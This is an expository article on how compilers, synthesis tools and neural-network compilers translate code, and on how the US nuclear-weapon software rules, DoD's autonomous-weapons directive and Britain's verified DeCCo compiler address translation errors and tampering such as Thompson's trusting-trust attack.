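# Verified compilers for weapon code and the compilation of neural networks for deployment

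## How programs and neural networks become running code

A toolchain is the set of tools that turn what an engineer writes into what a machine runs. For ordinary software it consists of a compiler, an assembler, a linker and a loader. For a chip it includes a synthesis tool, and for a neural network it includes a further compiler that rewrites the network for the processor that will run it. Engineers review and analyze a program mostly in the form in which they wrote it, but the machine executes only the toolchain's output. An error in translation can make a carefully checked program behave incorrectly, often without warning.

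In everyday software, compiler errors are rare compared with programmers' own mistakes. They matter more where a failure could kill people, as in nuclear weapon electronics, so engineers there use rules, mathematical proofs and checks on the finished product to guard against them. Neural networks go through their own long toolchains, and some steps deliberately change the arithmetic, which makes it harder even to define a correct translation.

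### From source code to a binary

The following three lines form the body of a function in C, a common language for embedded software:

```c
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

The function stores 1 in one byte and 255 in another, and returns 1 if the first number is larger and 0 otherwise. C widens both bytes to ordinary integers before comparing them, so the difference between "signed" and "unsigned" has no effect here and the answer is 0.

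A processor cannot execute these lines directly. GCC, a widely used family of compilers, translates them in up to four stages, always in the same order. Preprocessing expands abbreviations and pulls in other files. Compilation proper translates the result into assembly language, a readable notation for the processor's instructions. The compiler also optimizes at this stage, and since both values are fixed, it may reduce the whole function to "return 0". The assembler then encodes the instructions as bits and writes them to an object file. The linker combines this file with other object files into one executable file, the binary, which a loader copies into memory when the program starts.

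Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that the version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled this function to return 1. It did so at every optimization level, so turning optimization off, a common precaution, would not have helped. The base version of GCC did not have the bug, but Ubuntu's version carried many patches. The same eight bits represent 255 as an unsigned number and −1 as a signed one. Because 1 is larger than −1, a comparison that confuses the two types gives this wrong answer.

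A miscompilation occurs when a compiler turns correct source code into code that behaves differently, usually with no warning. The manual of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, describes this as the compiler inserting bugs into the programs it compiles.

### From a hardware description to a chip

Chip designers also start from text. In the hardware description language Verilog, the fragment `always @(posedge clk) y <= a + b;` sets y to the sum of a and b at each tick of the clock. Logic synthesis automatically translates such code into a network of logic gates. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, from the documentation of the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, traces this fragment through progressively lower-level descriptions.

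The first result is an adder whose output feeds a flip-flop, a memory cell that copies its input to its output when the clock ticks. In a simulation of the Verilog, the addition happens only at the tick, whereas the physical adder computes a + b all the time and only the flip-flop waits for the clock. The behavior of y should still be the same in both. Next, the synthesis tool replaces the adder with simple gates such as AND, OR and XOR. The list of gates and their connections is the netlist. In the last step, technology mapping, the tool rewrites the netlist to use only parts available on the target. For a custom chip, these come from the manufacturer's library of cells; for an FPGA, a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture, they are mostly small lookup tables. Other tools then place the parts and route the wires.

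Hardware design has a risk that software mostly lacks, because a simulator, a synthesis tool and sometimes a formal verification tool all process the same description and must interpret it the same way. The primer's example is the handling of signed expressions, which is closely related to the comparison that failed in Ubuntu's compiler. If the simulator and the synthesis tool differ on such a rule, the simulation can pass even though the chip is wrong. Designers usually compare simulations of the description with simulations of the netlist, but this covers only the inputs they try. Equivalence checking proves that the description and the netlist give the same outputs for all inputs.

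### From a trained network to an accelerator

A trained model is a neural network's graph of operations together with the numbers it learned in training, called weights. Running the model on new inputs is called inference. *torch.export* (2025), a documentation page for the widely used neural network framework PyTorch, contains a small example with four operations. The first, a convolution, slides 16 small filters over a color image of 256 by 256 pixels. The second adds a constant to each result. The third, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and the fourth, max-pooling, keeps only the largest number in each block of nine. The convolution alone produces about a million numbers, each the sum of 27 products and one learned offset.

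The engineer writes this network as a Python program. Export converts it to a graph of operations on arrays of numbers, with no Python code, and makes the weights explicit inputs. By default, the graph also fixes the input size. In one of PyTorch's examples, an exported network accepts batches of 32 but stops with an error on batches of 64 unless the engineer declares that dimension variable. PyTorch also offers torch.compile, a just-in-time compiler, which compiles the network while the program runs. It falls back to ordinary Python for any part of the model it cannot capture, and the code it executes can differ between runs, so there may be no single finished file to examine beforehand.

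In the next step, graph compilation, a compiler rewrites the graph and translates it into code for a particular chip. OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* describes the stages of XLA, a compiler that accepts networks from PyTorch and other frameworks. XLA first makes improvements that work on any processor, such as removing duplicate computations. It then optimizes for the target chip and may replace some operations with calls to ready-made library routines. For ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs), it uses LLVM, a toolkit that conventional compilers also use, to generate machine code.

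During compilation, kernel fusion combines operations into one routine. Without it, the small network's addition writes a million numbers to memory and the ReLU reads them all back. A fused routine adds the constant, replaces any negative result with zero and writes each number once. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* describes other decisions that don't appear in the engineer's source code. XLA chooses how to lay out each array in memory, tunes the choice of algorithm for each convolution, and assigns memory that several intermediate results share. Each decision is correct only if a certain condition holds. For instance, two results may share memory only if the program has finished with the first before it writes the second.

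Networks for phones and other small devices usually also go through quantization, which stores or computes the numbers with fewer bits and so rounds them. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's toolchain for such devices, quantizes the network after export, the stage at which it also optimizes the graph and divides it among hardware backends. A backend for Apple's, Qualcomm's or Arm's hardware can then rewrite its part of the graph again. PyTorch's *How ExecuTorch Works* describes export as preserving the semantics of the original program. Quantization does not preserve them, because it replaces the numbers with less precise ones.

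### What a correct translation preserves

A precise guarantee needs a definition of behavior. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy writes S for a source program, C for the compiled code, and S ⇓ B for "S executes with observable behavior B". A behavior records whether and how the program ends and every input and output operation it performs. It doesn't include running time or memory use, according to CompCert's manual, so code can be compiled correctly in this sense and still miss a deadline.

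One might ask that S and C have exactly the same behaviors. Leroy considers this too strong to be usable. The C language lets a compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, so the compiled code may show only one of several behaviors that the source permits. An optimizer may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, and then the compiled code keeps running where the source would have failed. Semantic preservation is therefore the weaker property

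S safe ⇒ (for every B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B).

A program is safe if none of its possible runs goes wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. The formula guarantees that every behavior of the compiled code C is one the source S allows, but only if S is safe.

An analysis tool could correctly prove that the three-line function always returns 0, and Ubuntu's binary would still return 1, because the proof is about S and the processor runs C. Semantic preservation extends the proof to C. If every behavior of S meets a specification, and every behavior of C is a behavior of S, then every behavior of C meets the specification too. Testing the binary can expose the compiler's errors as well as the programmer's, but only on the inputs that someone thought to try.

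Engineers have two ways to show that compiled code matches its source. The first is to prove the compiler correct once. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that any code it produces preserves the meaning of the source. It may also refuse to produce code, and Leroy observes that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, though useless. The second is translation validation, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks each translation. A separate program, the validator, compares the output with the input and accepts the output only if it can establish that the two match. The matching problem is undecidable in general, so a sound validator must reject some correct translations. The validator may also contain bugs. But Leroy shows that an unproved compiler followed by a validator that has been proved correct gives a guarantee as strong as a verified compiler's,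 and the validator may be a much smaller program to verify.

Either way, the proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof, such as the proof checker or the chip. Meaning preservation is transitive, so if each of a compiler's many passes preserves meaning, the whole compiler does too.

### Rounding, and the meaning of a network

Most networks compute in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits. The number 2^24, or 16,777,216, fits. The next whole number needs a 25th digit. It lies halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the usual rounding rule takes it back down to 16,777,216. Worked from left to right in single precision,

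2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 1. The computed result depends on the number format as well as the order of addition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the first sum gives 1 in double precision, the 64-bit format. They also show that double precision has the same dependence on order with larger numbers, at 2^53.

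This does not affect integer control logic. Integer addition gives the same result in any grouping as long as nothing overflows, and the three-line function has one right answer, so 1 is wrong. For floating-point code, conventional compilers often keep the order the programmer wrote. LLVM's *Update and extend the docs on floating-point reduction vectorization* (2025) explains that spreading a long sum fully over parallel units requires reordering, which can change the result; the programmer can permit it with an option such as `-ffast-math`. But Texas Instruments' compiler reorders such sums freely unless the programmer forbids it, according to the company's *Prevent Reordering of Associative Floating-Point Operations*.

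Network compilers could hardly work under the strict rule, because accelerators get much of their speed from adding many terms at once. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* defines the language in which frameworks pass graphs to XLA. It requires the terms of a sum to stay in order but lets each implementation choose where to put the brackets. For the terms 2^24, 1 and −2^24, adding the first two first gives 0 and adding the last two first gives 1, and the specification allows both answers. A sum of 27 terms has about 18 trillion possible bracketings, although for ordinary inputs their results usually differ only in the last digits. OpenXLA currently doesn't guarantee numerical accuracy, and it also leaves the exact meaning of quantized operations to the implementation.

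According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), PyTorch does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across releases, between a CPU and a GPU, or between an item processed alone and the same item in a batch. On recent Nvidia GPUs, it also runs convolutions by default in a mode that uses only 10 of the 23 fraction bits in each single-precision input. The small network's convolution can therefore run at lower precision even if no one has chosen to quantize it.

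For a neural network, it is not obvious what should count as the source S. Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, which is what a particular deployment environment computes given its number formats, order of operations, software and hardware. In general, no deployed network matches the theoretical one exactly, and running the network in its training framework is also a deployment.

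The formula for semantic preservation can still apply if the allowed behaviors include every result that some valid order produces. TorchLean, a formalization of neural networks for the Lean proof assistant, defines sums in this way and proves an error bound that holds for all such orders. Allowing several results weakens the guarantee. For example, if the network's next operation tests whether the sum above exceeds one half, either answer counts as correct.

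Engineers could instead require the compiled network's outputs to stay within some tolerance of the original's. But ten passes that each move an output by at most a thousandth can together move it by a hundredth, so correct passes guarantee a correct compiler only if their combined error is also limited. Even a translation within the tolerance can change a classifier's answer if its two highest scores are close enough together. Requiring bit-for-bit agreement with one chosen reference run would avoid both problems, but it would rule out quantization and much of the reordering that makes accelerators fast.

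## What US military rules ask of the toolchain

American bombers and land-based missiles rely on software to relay the orders that ready a nuclear weapon for use. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual usually cited as DAFMAN 91-119, sets the safety criteria for this software. Its rules cover how developers buy their tools, who repeats the compilation, and whether the code in the field is the code that passed review, but they do not require a verified compiler, or even a certified one.

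The strictest rules protect Critical Signals. These are the actions or messages that prepare a weapon for use, such as Prearm, Arm, Launch and Release, and the Safing Command that makes it safe again. Software that can start or alter a Critical Signal, or block a Safing Command, counts as nuclear critical.

Under paragraph 2.1.1, the manual's requirements generally apply to the product of any technology involving "automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". This includes compiled programs as well as FPGAs and custom chips, which engineers develop in much the same way and raise many of the same safety concerns. The requirements also cover scripts, configuration files and data files that affect how the weapon operates.

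Requirements with "shall" carry a code, such as T-1, that identifies who may waive them. Sentences with "should" are weaker and carry no code, and they include some of the most important ones about compilers.

The Air Force issued the manual in March 2020 and last changed it in August 2022. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts met for three days to rewrite it, partly to give weapon programs more flexibility. The Air Force expected to publish the new edition later in 2025, according to the caption of a photograph from the meeting on June 4, 2025 (U.S. Air Force, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025). No new edition appears to be public as of December 2026.

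### How developers buy their tools

Paragraph 8.2.10 exempts compilers from certification, although they produce most of the instructions that go into the weapon. Developers should choose mature tools from a reputable vendor, and the Air Force's nuclear weapons safety branch may disqualify a tool or vendor based on threat data. The rule is much stricter for open-source or commercial code that is itself installed in the weapon. Developers may generally use such code only if they can obtain its source and review it fully.

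Under paragraph 8.2.11, which is compulsory, developers must acquire any tool that turns source into object code in a way that prevents someone from inserting malicious code into the weapon. One way is a "blind buy", in which neither the toolmaker nor a malicious outsider can tell that the tool will be used to develop nuclear weapons. An attacker who knew the customer could send it a doctored copy. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to doctor the copies of many customers, any of whom might notice. Reviewers don't have to check the purchase if the developer's plan for managing supply-chain risk covers the tools.

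Blind buying does not protect against ordinary compiler bugs, which reach every customer. Some of the manual's language rules help a little. Developers must write new software in a mature, standardized language (Ada, C or C++), and they need permission to use assembly language. They must also follow industry coding guidelines and initialize every variable. These rules matter for compilation because semantic preservation covers only safe programs, and a C program that reads an uninitialized variable may not be safe.

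Paragraph 9.2 recommends these languages to make both compilation and execution reproducible. It therefore rules out just-in-time compilation, which PyTorch's torch.compile uses. Paragraph 9.2.5 also requires the software to keep the same static memory map, the assignment of code and data to addresses, after every restart. The safety branch discourages dynamic linking, which joins parts of a program only when it loads or runs, and paragraph 8.4 forbids software that can modify its own instructions. Just-in-time compilation, dynamic linking and self-modification can each change the instructions or their locations after the reviewers have finished.

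### Recompiling and comparing

An organization independent of the developer reviews the software before certification. For nuclear critical software, it performs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). Some less critical components, such as those that pass on targeting data or test the weapon system's equipment, get a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE). In an NSATE, reviewers check that the software meets its safety requirements and assume any faults are accidental. In an NSCCA, they also look for sabotage and for anything the software could do beyond its authorized functions.

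The reviewers must not belong to the same company as the developers or tell the developers their test methods. The developers must wait at least three years before bringing a former reviewer onto the project.

Reviewers evaluate the software as source code, which should be readable even if another program generated it. A review of the source leaves open whether the delivered binary came from that source. U.S. Air Force reviewers should therefore finish both kinds of review as follows (paragraphs 4.5.1 and 4.6.2, with 4.5.6 and 4.6.8 on the tools):

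1. They assemble their own copy of the toolchain. The developer provides only what they need to duplicate its setup, and they get everything else from the original provider, such as the tool company.
2. They recompile the source.
3. They compare the result bit for bit with the developer's object file. Where necessary, they disassemble it, which turns the bits back into assembly language.

The reviewers must assemble their own toolchain, but the recompilation and the comparison are only recommendations.

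The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can recreate an identical file. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible because the tools may record harmless details, such as the date, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. Two honest builds then differ, and a malicious change could go unnoticed among the differences. Developers can avoid this by fixing the date and the other varying values in advance. Disassembly also helps by showing a reviewer whether two files differ in their instructions or only in a date. Both organizations should also use the same toolchain, since another compiler, or even another version of the same one, would normally generate different instructions.

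If a developer adds a hidden command to the source, builds the binary, and then removes the command before handing the source over, the reviewers' rebuilt file will lack the command and won't match the developer's binary. The comparison would also detect a binary that someone altered after the build or built from the wrong version of the source. It would detect tampering with the compiler on the developer's machine too, if the reviewers' copy is clean and the tampering affects this program.

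The comparison cannot reveal an error that both copies of the compiler share. If both organizations had used Ubuntu's faulty compiler from the previous section, they would have built the same wrong code and the files would have matched, even if the second copy had been bought separately. The reviewers might still catch such a bug in testing, because paragraph 5.3.1 requires them to run the production software on hardware equivalent to the weapon's, or on a demonstrably equivalent simulation.

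Even a correct compiler can remove a required security measure. Paragraph 8.11.10 requires the software to erase authorization codes after transmitting them, by writing an unrelated value over every memory location that held them. C compilers often delete such writes if the program never reads that memory again. Semantic preservation allows this, because the leftover contents of memory are not part of the program's observable behavior. The authorization codes could therefore remain in memory even if the source includes the erasure and the developer's and reviewers' binaries match. Programmers can prevent the deletion by marking the memory "volatile", which requires the compiler to keep the write. To confirm that the codes are gone, reviewers have to inspect the binary or the memory of the running machine.

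### A compiler that reinserts its own sabotage

Sabotage can also survive a rebuild, even if the compiler's source code is clean. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

The attack works because many C compilers are written in C. Engineers use an existing compiler binary to compile the source of the next version, so information can pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source. Thompson began with a harmless example, the C notation `\v` for the vertical tab, which has character code 11. The first time programmers add this notation to a compiler, they have to write the number 11 in its source. Once they have a binary that translates `\v` into 11, they can replace the number in the source with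 `\v`. Every later binary still contains the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

An attacker can pass on something worse in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognizes the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it now produces a version that also accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code, which recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the output.
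3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. Anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source must use the installed binary, which puts both additions back. Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect someone who uses an untrusted compiler, and that the same attack could work through an assembler, a loader or processor microcode.

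If the developer and the reviewers of a weapon program both used such a compiler, their binaries would match and both would contain the sabotage. Blind buying does make the attack harder, because the added code has to recognize its target. Unlike the login program's source, a weapon program's source isn't public, so an outsider would have to guess what pattern to look for. An insider might know one but would still have to get the sabotage into a commercial compiler.

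David A. Wheeler described a way to detect the attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. The check needs a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same sabotage. Write s for the source of the suspect compiler, A for its binary, and T for the second compiler. A(s) means the file that A produces from s. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the check runs as follows:

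1. Compile s with A, and confirm that the result is A again: A(s) = A.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result X: X = T(s).
3. Compile s with X, and call the result Y: Y = X(s).
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will normally contain different instructions because different compilers produced them, so comparing them directly would be useless. But if A has not been sabotaged, both are translations of the same program, s, and should produce the same output from the same input. Given s, A produces A and X produces Y, so Y and A must be identical. If A contains Thompson's sabotage, it still reproduces itself in step 1. But X was compiled from clean source by a different compiler and has no sabotage to pass on, so Y differs from A.

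The second compiler only has to translate s correctly. It can be slow, have other bugs, or even be untrustworthy in general. The compiler in s must also be deterministic, and its source must not rely on behavior that the language leaves open.

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. The files did not match at first. Wheeler traced the differences to defects in the Tiny C Compiler, including one in its handling of signed values, and got a match after dealing with them. In the dissertation, Wheeler also applied the method to GCC, with Intel's compiler as the second compiler, and used it to detect deliberate sabotage in a Lisp compiler.

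A match shows that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source to check that it is right. If the bug in Ubuntu's compiler came from one of Ubuntu's patches to the source, a binary that matched the source would contain the bug, and diverse double-compiling would not detect it. The method also requires the compiler's source, which sellers of commercial compilers often keep private. DAFMAN 91-119 does not mention diverse double-compiling.

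### Stricter rules for chips

Reviewers of chips must compare the toolchain's output with the engineer's own description, whereas reviewers of software compare one compiler output with another. Paragraph 10.4.3 requires reviewers to verify that the programming file for an FPGA or similar device matches the hardware description used in the build, and paragraph 10.5.2 that a finished custom chip is logically equivalent to its source code. Comparing the output with a recompiled copy would not meet either requirement, because a faulty synthesis tool could produce the same wrong circuit both times.

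The U.S. Air Force rules on chips mainly address the threat of tampering. Anyone with access can easily reprogram an FPGA, and a manufacturer could add logic to a custom chip after receiving the design data. Comparing the circuit with its description to find added logic should also reveal accidental errors introduced by the synthesis tool, a side benefit that the software rules lack.

How much the check covers depends on the stage at which reviewers perform it. For FPGAs, the manual gives the example of establishing that the netlist is equivalent to the hardware description, which engineers can do with equivalence checking. Another tool then converts the netlist into the programming file, so the check could miss an error in that conversion. For custom chips, the manual calls for "more sophisticated" methods without naming any. Equivalence checking alone cannot show that the manufactured chip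 contains the circuit in the description.

The manual does not explain why its requirements are less strict for compiled software. A likely reason is that chip designers can buy mature equivalence checkers, while comparable tools for compiled C programs are rare. A processor inside an FPGA or custom chip falls under both sets of rules. Reviewers must check that the circuit matches its description, but the program running on the processor only has to meet the software rules.

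### Keeping the certified code in the field

Paragraph 8.3.3 allows a program to field only certified configurations, so that the earlier checks apply to the software the weapon runs. Reviewers should prove that the proposed operational software is identical to the certified version, for example with another bit-for-bit comparison. The weapon must also verify its instructions before executing them, use methods such as cryptographic secure boot to reject untrusted software, and revert to a safe state if it detects an unauthorized change to its code while running.

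If a program rebuilds a component with a changed toolchain or moves it to a different processor, the component should go through the same kind of review again (NSCCA or NSATE), even if its source is unchanged. The new review should focus on the effects of the change. Rebuilding nuclear critical software with unchanged source and tools still calls for regression testing. The developer should also provide evidence that the critical part is identical to the certified version, possibly by comparing intermediate stages of the build.

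The same principle applies to software from outside the Air Force. The Department of Energy provides the warheads and bombs, and software it has qualified for its own equipment does not need Air Force certification. The exemption holds only if the operating and development environments are identical to those in which the department qualified the software. Paragraph 2.5.1 lists compilers, processor architecture, clock rates and operating systems among the things that must stay the same. Software from the National Security Agency has a similar exemption with the same condition.

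### Retesting autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones. It applies to the whole department and has much less technical detail than the nuclear manual.

The directive requires weapons to undergo rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic testing. After a system's initial operational test, military departments must also test "any changes to the system". They and the Pentagon's research and testing offices must watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for further tests.

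Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons that apply lethal force before development and again before fielding. The exceptions are mainly certain supervised defensive systems. A modified version needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

If a weapon's target-recognition network passed its tests with 32-bit numbers and engineers later quantize it to 8 bits to fit a smaller processor, the words "any changes" would seem to require new tests. New senior approval is less likely, because the program could argue that the algorithm is substantially the same. It is less clear whether upgrading the graph compiler would require new tests, because the network and its weights stay the same, and a program that doesn't regard the toolchain as part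 of the system might see no change to test. The nuclear manual removes this doubt by naming the toolchain. The directive's policy section and the duties it assigns to the research, testing and AI offices do not mention compilers, quantization or the conversion of a trained model.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible for detailed guidance on testing AI in these weapons. The provision assigning this responsibility does not specify whether the guidance must cover converted models.

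The directive is due for revision. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as its latest update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was September 3. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending on July 24, and no new version appears to be public as of December 2026.

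US senator Gallego (2026) questioned, in a letter about the revision, whether such a short deadline left time to analyze the risks to American service members. Gallego also pointed to the memorandum's aim of adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. Engineers would typically have to export and recompile such a model, and often quantize it, to run it on the small computer inside a weapon.

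## The compiler proved correct for Britain's Arming System Processor

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes the country's nuclear warheads, went further than the US rules require by commissioning a compiler, proved correct, for its own chip, the Arming System Processor. The software company Logica developed the compiler between 1992 and 2001 and named the project DeCCo, for "Demonstrably Correct Compiler".

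DeCCo grew out of a study Logica did in 1990 for the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defense laboratory. Stepney explains in *High Integrity Compilation* (1993) that engineers at the time tended to write critical programs in assembly language because they did not trust compilers, but the programs were becoming too large to write that way. Logica's team worked out how to specify a compiler mathematically and prove it correct, and Stepney, Whitley and colleagues (1991) described a small prototype in *A Demonstrably Correct Compiler*. Stepney and Nabney (2003) report in *The DeCCo Project Papers* that engineers at AWE read about the study and contacted Logica.

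### Meanings and templates

Proving that a translation preserves meaning requires first defining what programs in both languages mean. Logica wrote these definitions in Z, a notation based on set theory. The source language is Pasp, a small relative of Pascal, and the target is Asp, the processor's assembly language.

In Pasp, a state σ gives each variable a value. The meaning of an expression, written M, is a function from states to values, so M[x](σ) is simply σ(x), and M[e1 + e2](σ) is M[e1](σ) + M[e2](σ). The meaning of a statement is a function from states to states. For an assignment, which gives the variable x the value of the expression e, it is

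M[x := e](σ) = σ ⊕ {x ↦ M[e](σ)}.

The symbol ⊕ means that the new state agrees with σ everywhere except at x, which now has the value of e.

An Asp state records the contents of the registers and memory. The meaning of a sequence of instructions is a change of state, but jumps complicate the definition. In the sequence "jump, store", the processor skips the store, so the meaning of the pair is not the effect of the jump followed by the effect of the store. Logica adopted the usual solution, which is to give the meaning function an extra argument called a continuation. This is the computation that follows if the instruction does not jump.

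The compiler, written O, is a set of templates, one for each construct in Pasp. A template is a list of Asp instructions with gaps for the code of the construct's parts. Stepney, in *Incremental Development of a High Integrity Compiler* (1998), gives a simplified template for assignment, in which ρ(x) is the memory location of x:

O[x := e] = O[e], followed by "store ρ(x)".

The code for e leaves its value in a register, and the store instruction copies the register to x's location. The template is correct if

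M[x := e] = A[O[x := e]].

In words, running the translated instructions must change the state exactly as the definition of Pasp says the assignment should.

The proof of this simplified version assumes that the templates for expressions are correct, so the code for e puts M[e](σ) in the register and leaves the variables unchanged. The store instruction then copies that value to location ρ(x) and changes no other location. Since ρ gives each variable its own location, only x changes, and its new value is M[e](σ), as the definition requires.

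The proof deals first with constants and variables, then with expressions built from smaller expressions, and then with statements. When it reaches statements, it may therefore assume that the expression templates are correct. This way, a finite number of template proofs covers Pasp programs of any length.

Leroy considers such an equality too strong for C, but Pasp's definition gives each program a single result, and the compiler does little optimization. The equality still applies only to programs with a defined meaning. For example, Pasp has enumerated types, whose values come from a fixed list of names, and the proof allows any result if a program tries to move past the last name.

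### The real assignment template

The real template is longer because Pasp has 16-bit numbers and the processor works mostly on 8 bits at a time. A pair of 8-bit registers, AB, can hold one 16-bit number. The processor also has a 16-bit register, C, and an address register, D, which selects the memory location that an instruction reads or writes.

*The DeCCo project papers III* (Stepney and Nabney, 2003) gives the template in ten steps. In the table below, α is the address of x, v is the value of e, and s is the address of two scratch bytes, which the compiler reserves separately for the main program and for each procedure or function. A dash means that the contents don't matter.

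| Step | AB | C | D | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the address of x | α | – | – | |
| 2. Point D at the scratch bytes | α | – | s | |
| 3. Store AB where D points | α | – | s | s holds α |
| 4. Compute e | v | – | – | |
| 5. Copy AB to C | v | v | – | |
| 6. Point D at the scratch bytes | v | v | s | |
| 7. Load AB from where D points | α | v | s | |
| 8. Copy AB to D | α | v | α | |
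| 9. Copy C to AB | v | v | α | |
| 10. Store AB where D points | v | v | α | x holds v |

*The DeCCo project papers V* (Stepney, 2003) proves the template correct in much the same way, by writing out the registers and memory after each instruction. Steps 1 and 4 stand for whole blocks of code, which have their own proofs. If x is an element of an array, for instance, step 1 has to calculate its address from the indexes.

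Pasp and Asp also represent values differently. If x is 300, the Pasp state contains the number 300. The Asp state contains 44 at address α and 1 at the next address, because the low byte comes first and 1 × 256 + 44 = 300. A "retrieve relation" defines which Asp states represent which Pasp states, and the two sides of the equation have to match under this relation.

The template needs the scratch bytes because steps 1 and 4 both leave their results in AB, and the second would otherwise overwrite the first. Step 4 must therefore leave the scratch bytes unchanged. The expression e may call a function that makes assignments, but that function has its own scratch bytes. A function that called itself would reuse the same two bytes and could replace α with another address, making the outer assignment write to the wrong place. Pasp rules this out by forbidding recursion. Stepney's proof relies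 on the scratch bytes staying unchanged during step 4, but the assumption it cites for that step covers only the contents of AB.

### Keeping the language small

Pasp has 16-bit unsigned numbers, bytes, true-or-false values, enumerated types and arrays, as well as loops, procedures, functions and separately compiled modules. It has no recursion, pointers or floating-point numbers. Stepney says these were left out because the language is used for high-integrity software, but their absence also makes the proof easier. Without floating point, for example, there is no rounding to define, and each sum is either exact or overflows. The templates for addition end with an instruction that halts the processor on overflow, so the program can't continue with a wrong number.

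AWE kept the processor simple as well, with few registers and few ways of addressing memory. Its engineers changed the design as the compiler developed, adding a 16-bit register early on to simplify access to arrays. Logica's work on procedures and functions later helped them design instructions for handling a stack.

The proof assumes that each module has already passed checks on its declarations and types. Another check looks for variables that a program uses before giving them a value.

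Logica gave up some speed to keep the proofs manageable. Stepney and Nabney write that they chose clarity over efficiency wherever the two conflicted. For example, the definition of Pasp turns each "case" statement, which chooses among several branches, into nested "if" statements. The compiler does the same, so the proof for "case" follows directly from the other proofs. A reader can also match the compiled code to the source fairly easily, since each construct produces a recognizable block of instructions. Logica later made some optimizations. For example, the compiler at first inserted the full code for multiplication or division at every use, but a later version called a shared copy instead.

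Even for this small language, the specifications were long. By 1998 they came to about 150 pages of Z for Pasp, 50 for Asp, 100 for the templates and 20 for the linker. Much of the templates' length came from doing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit instructions. Two people wrote the specifications and proofs, and two others, in an office 100 miles away, wrote the compiler from them. Stepney reports that they rarely needed to discuss the specification because it was so precise.

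### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

While Logica was still extending the compiler, AWE asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory had test suites that regularly broke Ada compilers. It wrote a version for Pasp and found only two issues.

One of them was a deliberate choice, not an error. The compiler did not handle the smallest integer as Pascal does because Logica had defined Pasp's smallest integer to be one higher than Pascal's to simplify the proof. The team could point to the line in the specification that left the test program's behavior undefined.

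The other was a real bug in 16-bit division, which gave wrong answers for some divisors. The processor can divide a 16-bit number by a single byte. For a two-byte divisor, the compiler's template has to do long division in base 256, using an algorithm from Donald Knuth's textbook *Seminumerical Algorithms*. As in long division at school, the method estimates the answer from the leading digits and then corrects it. The corrected template divides 1021 by 511 as follows:

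1. It multiplies both numbers by 128, which gives 130,688 and 65,408. The answer stays the same, but the divisor's leading byte is now at least 128, which makes the estimate more accurate.
2. It estimates the answer from the leading bytes. In base 256, the numbers are (1, 254, 128) and (255, 128), so it divides 1 × 256 + 254 = 510 by 255 and gets 2.
3. It checks the estimate. Since 2 × 65,408 is 130,816, which is more than 130,688, the estimate is too large and the template reduces it to 1.

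The original division template did not handle what Stepney calls a minor case in Knuth's algorithm. Logica was developing the compiler in stages and had not yet proved this part. After fixing the template, the team tested it on all 2^16 × 2^16 pairs of numbers, about 4.3 billion divisions. An exhaustive test was feasible only because the numbers were 16 bits long; 64-bit numbers would give 2^128 pairs. Stepney points out that the test was not a proof, because it compared the template's answers with the results of the test computer's own division.

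Logica later proved the division template correct. Knuth had shown that the estimate is never too small and at most two too large. Stepney proves that for two-byte numbers it is at most one too large, so a single correction is enough. The finished template has about 200 instructions.

The laboratory found no bugs in the parts that Logica had already proved, and Stepney takes this as evidence that the proofs made the compiler more reliable. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one round of testing. Division is also one of the most complicated templates, so a bug was more likely there anyway.

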